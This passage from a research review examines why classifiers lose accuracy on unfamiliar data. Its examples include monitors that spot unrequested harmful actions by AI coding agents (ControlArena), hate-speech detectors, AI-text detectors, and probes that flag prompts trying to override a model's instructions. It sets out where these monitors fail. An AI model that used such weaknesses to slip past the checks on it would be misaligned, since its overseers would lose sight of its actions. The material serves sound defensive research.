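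Their classifiers read a set of criteria and a text, then answer 1 if the text meets the criteria and 0 if it doesn't. Each model was finetuned on film-review sentiment, on synthetic conversations in which users seek help with chemical weapons or cyberattacks, or on records of AI systems doing coding tasks. In the coding dataset, ControlArena, the classifier has to spot a harmful action that nobody asked for.

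Performance here is measured by AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful example higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. On new ControlArena settings, training only on cyberattack conversations improved AUC by 75% as much as training on ControlArena itself. For instance, if direct training had raised AUC from 0.70 to 0.90, training on cyberattack conversations would have raised it to 0.85. The other training tasks helped less, so the benefit depends on how close the training domain is to the test domain.

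Martin and Roger also trained a model on both datasets, each with its own prompt. Adding cyberattack conversations kept improving the model's performance on ControlArena, even when those conversations outnumbered the ControlArena examples by 14 to 1. Rewording the criteria at test time, or asking for "yes" and "no" instead of 1 and 0, made no difference.

In these experiments, finetuned models did better than models that were only prompted, even on domains the finetuned models had not trained on. As with Llama-2, neither the finetuned nor the prompted models reasoned before answering. The finetuned models failed when they were asked a new question about familiar text.

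Martin and Roger describe two such failures, which they call overflowing and sticking. In the first, a model trained to recognise cyberattacks also flagged requests about chemical weapons and misinformation, although its prompt asked only about cyberattacks. In the second, a model trained on harmful requests was given the same kind of text and asked whether the user was French. It kept answering "yes" to the harmful requests, even though it had answered the question correctly before finetuning.

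Finetuning on one task doesn't require a model to use the question in its prompt. If that question is about cyberattacks in every training example, a model that ignores the prompt has the same loss as one that follows it. This is another case of underspecification, in which the classifier can ignore the instruction. Adding a tag such as "mascara:" to a review can resolve concept shift only if the training data contain more than one tag, and a prompt can resolve it only if the data contain more than one prompt.

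Further training on a wide range of instructions largely corrected both failures, with only a small loss on the original classification task. When Martin and Roger shuffled 3,000 classification examples in with 200,000 instructions, much of the benefit of the classification examples disappeared, because each one trains the model on a single token, while the response to an ordinary instruction averages about 4,000 tokens. When the model trained on the classification examples first and the instructions afterwards, it kept most of what it had learned.

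The evidence still comes mainly from one family of models and a few tasks, several of which use synthetic text. Qwen3 dates from 2025, and none of the experiments that compare finetuning with prompting on ordinary English text covers a model released in 2026. A newer model may have higher prompted accuracy and therefore more accuracy to lose from narrow training, or it may have been trained on enough instructions to keep following them after finetuning.

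## Does the drop appear in moderation and security classifiers?

Classifiers that filter comments, detect AI-generated text or screen prompts sent to a language model often receive text from sources that were not in their training data, because topics, users and language models keep changing. Studies of all three uses report large drops on such text. However, some do not show whether the classifier transferred poorly or the new test was harder, and some of the best-known figures come from classifiers much simpler than a finetuned language model.

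### How people collect hate speech

Hateful posts are rare in random samples of tweets, so people who build datasets often search for particular words, topics or accounts. If a team collects hateful tweets from discussions of an immigration law and harmless tweets from everywhere else, the word "border" will predict hate in the dataset. A classifier that learns this may flag a traffic report about queues at the border. Wiegand and colleagues studied such biased sampling in 2019, and Fortuna and colleagues studied transfer between toxicity datasets in 2021.

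Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025) tested a related problem under more controlled conditions in *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*. In real posts, certain insults tend to be used against certain groups. Comparisons with terrorists, for example, are often aimed at Muslims, and a classifier may fail to recognise the same insult when it is aimed at someone else. Calabrese and colleagues started from PLEAD, a dataset of real posts in which annotators had marked elements such as the target and the threat. They then used language models to generate about 364,000 posts in which every target occurs equally often with every kind of hostile expression.

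The researchers finetuned Gemma-2-9B, an open model with nine billion weights, to label threatening speech, training it on either PLEAD or a similar number of the synthetic posts. The scores are a form of F1, which combines precision (the share of positive labels that are right) with recall (the share of real cases found).

| Trained on | Tested on PLEAD | Tested on synthetic posts |
|---|---|---|
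| PLEAD | 73.8 | 56.6 |
| Synthetic posts | 73.0 | 76.1 |

A model trained on the synthetic posts scores 76.1, so they are not a harder test. The target drop is 19 points for the model trained on real posts and less than one point for the model trained on synthetic posts. We would expect this gap if the model trained on real posts had learned the usual pairings of insult and target. But the synthetic posts also read differently from real ones, and they reuse phrases from PLEAD, which makes transfer from them to PLEAD easier.

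### Detectors already in use

In *HATEBENCH*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested eight popular hate speech detectors without retraining them. Two are commercial services, Google's Perspective and OpenAI's Moderation, and the other six are finetuned versions of BERT or RoBERTa. On ten datasets of human-written text, the detectors tended to do better on the data they had trained on. One version of Detoxify, a BERT model trained only on Wikipedia comments, had an F1 of 0.905 on the Wikipedia validation set and 0.737 on the Wikipedia test set, and did markedly worse on other datasets.

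On a collection of comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, its F1 was 0.595. That is 31 points below its validation score, but more than half of the drop had already appeared on Wikipedia's own test comments. The eight detectors' F1 scores on this collection ranged from 0.543 to 0.742. The best was TweetHate, a RoBERTa model trained on 13 Twitter datasets, which fits earlier evidence that varied training data help. Its lead may also be partly due to the tweets in the test collection.

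Shen and colleagues excluded three detectors whose makers defined hate differently or did not define it, so the label mismatch is smaller than in many comparisons. But they did not train any detector on the mixed collection, so the target drop there is unknown.

Text from an unfamiliar source can also be easier to classify. All eight detectors scored higher on text generated by language models (F1 between 0.730 and 0.864) than on the mixed collection. Shen and colleagues had prompted the models for positive or negative statements about a group, which may have made many of the labels obvious.

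However, Perspective's F1 was much lower on text from GPT-4 (0.621) than on text from GPT-3.5 (0.878). Its accuracy on the harmless samples was 46.3% for GPT-4 and 81.5% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 used profanity in 53% of its harmless samples, often to emphasize a compliment, compared with 17% for GPT-3.5. Profanity may therefore mislead a detector in the same way as identity terms. Confirming this would require retesting the same samples with the profanity removed.

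### One model trained on 36 datasets

Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, tried to make a detector more general by training it on almost all the available data. They finetuned Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion weights, on about 650,000 examples from 36 English datasets. Other researchers had merged such datasets by reducing every label to "hateful" or "not hateful", but Edman and colleagues kept the original labels and turned each task into a question, such as whether a text is misogynistic or which group it targets.

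They tested the model on 17 tasks from nine of the datasets. For each of the nine, they also trained a model on all the other datasets, so the test dataset was unseen. The table compares these models with the original Qwen3-4B, which was only prompted, and with models finetuned on one dataset each. Most scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label. The second row shows the average score on the ten classification tasks that have a counterpart in another dataset.

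| Tasks | Prompted only | Test dataset left out | Test dataset only | All datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 50.4 | 56.4 | 68.0 | 70.3 |
| Ten with a counterpart | 59.4 | 65.8 | 69.3 | 70.8 |

The target drop is 11.6 points over all 17 tasks, but only a little over three points over the ten tasks with a counterpart. Most of the other seven tasks require something the model can't learn from the remaining datasets, such as sorting sexist posts into categories that only one dataset uses. Much of the larger drop therefore comes from unfamiliar tasks rather than unfamiliar posts. On three of the ten tasks with a counterpart, the model trained without the dataset scored higher than the one trained on it alone.

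On six of the 17 tasks, the model trained only on the other datasets scored lower than the prompted model. Three of these tasks involve deciding whether a post is targeted. In the HatEval dataset, a tweet counts as targeted only if it is aimed at an individual, while other datasets also count groups. About half of HatEval's examples are targeted, compared with 85% and 88% in the other two datasets. A model trained on those two learns a definition and a proportion that are both wrong for HatEval. This is a mixture of concept shift and label shift, and exposing the model to more hateful posts would not correct it.

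Edman and colleagues claim that specialised BERT models cannot generalise in this way. This is true for new label sets, because a BERT classifier can only choose from a fixed list of labels. But many of the tasks are yes-or-no questions, which a BERT model trained on the other datasets could have answered. Edman and colleagues did not test this, so their results don't show how much of the benefit comes from the larger language model and how much from using 36 datasets.

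### Who wrote this text?

A detector of AI-generated text classifies a text as written by a person or by a language model. It has to work on new genres and on text from new language models, each with its own style.

In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained four simple, standard classifiers, not finetuned language models, on 30 measurements of each text, such as readability, the share of pronouns and the variation in sentence length. Their benchmarks were PAN CLEF, which contains essays, news and fiction, and COLING, which covers more genres, including scientific papers and peer reviews. The table shows F1 scores.

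| Classifier | PAN CLEF, tested on PAN CLEF | PAN CLEF, tested on COLING | COLING, tested on COLING | COLING, tested on PAN CLEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 97.34 | 76.59 | 76.79 | 78.05 |
| XGBoost | 96.94 | 67.23 | 78.53 | 78.56 |
| Random forest | 95.82 | 74.86 | 80.25 | 79.95 |
| Logistic regression | 95.48 | 76.53 | 75.50 | 82.84 |

XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, has the largest source drop. After training on PAN CLEF, it scored almost 30 points lower on COLING than on PAN CLEF. But it scored only 78.53 on COLING even when trained on COLING, so its target drop is 11.3 points and the other 18.4 reflect a harder test. The support vector machine's target drop is 0.2 points. Logistic regression did slightly better on COLING after training on PAN CLEF than after training on COLING itself.

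In the other direction, from COLING to PAN CLEF, scores stayed about the same or rose, so training on COLING seems to transfer well. Pudasaini and colleagues suggest that COLING's variety may produce more robust classifiers, though they acknowledge that COLING may simply be the harder task. The second explanation fits the target drops better, since classifiers trained on PAN CLEF score 13 to 19 points higher on PAN CLEF than those trained on COLING. Calderon and colleagues would call these unobserved drops. Measured this way, the larger loss comes from training on COLING, not PAN CLEF.

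Even that comparison may make the classifiers look better than they are. About 62% of COLING's validation texts and 64% of PAN CLEF's are AI-generated. At those proportions, labelling every text as AI-generated would give an F1 of 76.9 on COLING and 78.4 on PAN CLEF. Six of the eight cross-dataset scores in the table are within about two points of these values. If the COLING test texts have the same proportions, most of the classifiers may have learned almost nothing that transfers between the two datasets.

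Some of the measurements separate AI-generated from human text differently in the two benchmarks. The AI-generated texts have a more varied vocabulary than the human ones in PAN CLEF, where the ratio of different words to total words is 0.590 for AI and 0.555 for human text, but a less varied one in COLING, where the ratios are 0.608 and 0.626. Much of PAN CLEF's human writing is fiction, while COLING's comes from sources such as Wikipedia and Reddit. A classifier trained on PAN CLEF could therefore learn what separates novels from chatbot prose and then apply it to encyclopedia articles. Pudasaini and colleagues also found that the measurements that most influenced the classifiers' predictions differed markedly between the two benchmarks.

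*TSM-BENCH* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors of machine-generated text, including two finetuned multilingual encoders, XLM-RoBERTa and mDeBERTa. Most benchmarks for this task contain generic text, written in response to a prompt such as "Write an article about machine learning". Wikipedia editors more often use a language model for a specific job, such as summarising an article or rewording a biased sentence, and the result is closer to human writing. Detectors trained on labelled examples were up to 10% less accurate on text from these editing tasks than on generic text.

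Quaremba and colleagues also found that models finetuned on text from editing tasks could detect generic text, even in other domains, but models finetuned on generic text did poorly on text from editing tasks. They conclude that training on generic text makes a model overfit to superficial traces of machine writing. This is plausible, but generic text is also easier to detect, which could explain some of the asymmetry. The finding comes from a benchmark that covers Portuguese and Vietnamese as well as English.

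### Holding out a whole dataset

Security classifiers check prompts for requests for harmful content and attempts to override a language model's instructions. Their published scores are often close to perfect, but Fomin (2026) argues in *When Benchmarks Lie* that the usual way of testing inflates them. Fomin works for Zenity, a security company, so his comparisons with other firms' detectors should be read with caution. His employer matters less for his main result, which makes his own classifiers look worse.

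These classifiers are linear probes, so the language model is not finetuned. Fomin ran each prompt through Llama-3.1-8B, recorded the 4,096 numbers in its final layer at the end of the user's message, and trained a logistic regression on them to predict whether the prompt was malicious. He used about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, two of which he merged because they were very similar.

In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, the researcher pools all the prompts, divides them into five parts, and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. Each test prompt is new, but the classifier has trained on others from the same dataset. In leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, the researcher tests on each dataset in turn after training on all the others.

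Fomin compared the two methods by AUC, the ranking measure that Martin and Roger also used. AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 on held-out datasets. This means that out of every 1,000 pairs of one malicious and one harmless prompt, the classifier put 4 in the wrong order under cross-validation and 88 on held-out datasets. With three other language models, AUC fell from at least 0.998 to between 0.829 and 0.920.

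The second figure combines predictions from 17 separately trained probes. If one probe gives consistently higher scores than the others, the combined AUC falls even if no probe ranks its own prompts badly. The accuracy figures avoid this problem and also show losses, though of varying size. On ordinary emails from the company Enron, accuracy was 99.2% when the training data included other Enron emails and 82.6% when it did not, so the probe flagged about one harmless email in six. On another dataset, accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. Small differences are uninformative because the two figures for each dataset come from different samples.

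### When the dataset gives away the label

Of the 17 datasets, six contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. Every Enron email is harmless, for example, so a classifier can label one correctly just by recognising its source, perhaps from the layout. The source dataset is therefore a spurious feature, which predicts the label perfectly in these 11 datasets but doesn't help classify an email from another company.

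Suppose a classifier knew only which dataset a prompt came from and always predicted that dataset's more common label. Based on the dataset sizes, it would correctly label all 64,000 prompts in the single-label datasets and about 90% of the whole pool. If it instead scored each prompt by the share of malicious prompts in its dataset, its AUC would be 0.974, higher than the 0.912 that the real probe achieved on held-out datasets.

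A probe could easily learn which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin trained another classifier to name the dataset from the same activations, and it was right 89.1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 96.6% with sparse features, which rewrite the activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. As with the hypothesis-only classifiers in NLI, this result shows that the cue is available, but not that the malicious-prompt classifier uses it.

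The evidence that classifiers use dataset-specific shortcuts is mixed. Fomin retrained a classifier without each dataset in turn and tracked the 50 sparse features with the largest weights. For 14 of them, leaving out a single dataset at least halved the weight or reversed its sign, which suggests that they depended on that dataset. But setting all 14 to zero changed the AUC on held-out datasets by only 0.1 points, probably because other features carried much the same information. He therefore does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap.

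Single-label datasets can't explain the whole gap either, because the gap was 12.5 points on five datasets that contain substantial shares of both kinds of prompt. The probe could have learned cues that work within only one of these datasets, but the datasets also cover different kinds of malicious prompt and may define "malicious" differently. When Fomin held out both collections of plainly harmful requests together instead of one at a time, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. The probe seems to have needed training examples of that kind of request, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean it had learned a shortcut.

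### Seven attempts to close the gap

Fomin tried seven standard remedies, six on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Gemma-3-27B. The table shows how each changed average accuracy on held-out datasets.

| Remedy | Change, in points |
|---|---|
| Train against a second classifier that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight examples so that every dataset counts equally | −1.0 |
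| Weight examples so that large datasets count somewhat less | −0.5 |
| Weight the kinds of malicious prompt equally | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless examples | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Remove the unstable sparse features (Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

None of these methods made much difference. Removing the directions that identify the dataset lowered accuracy overall, although it raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one dataset and lowered it by 34.4 on another. When Fomin removed 16 random directions instead, accuracy hardly changed, so the directions that identify a dataset must also contain information about whether a prompt is malicious. Bias-only models in NLI had a similar problem, because they captured real evidence about meaning as well as artifacts. Fomin did not search every setting of these methods, so better tuning might improve some of the figures.

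The results may not carry over to finetuned classifiers, because finetuning, unlike linear probing, changes the features. Fomin also tested two DeBERTa detectors that other companies had finetuned to recognise malicious prompts. One flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. The other flagged only 4.2% of them but caught none of the plainly harmful requests, which its makers may not have intended it to catch. These figures don't measure a drop, because there are no scores on the detectors' own training sources to compare them with.

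A direct test would finetune DeBERTa once for each held-out dataset. Fomin warns that finetuning could make his protocol take too much compute, since it needs one training run per dataset. But Edman and colleagues trained nine hate speech models this way, each with four billion weights, and report that training a model of that size on their full data took about a day on a single H100 processor.
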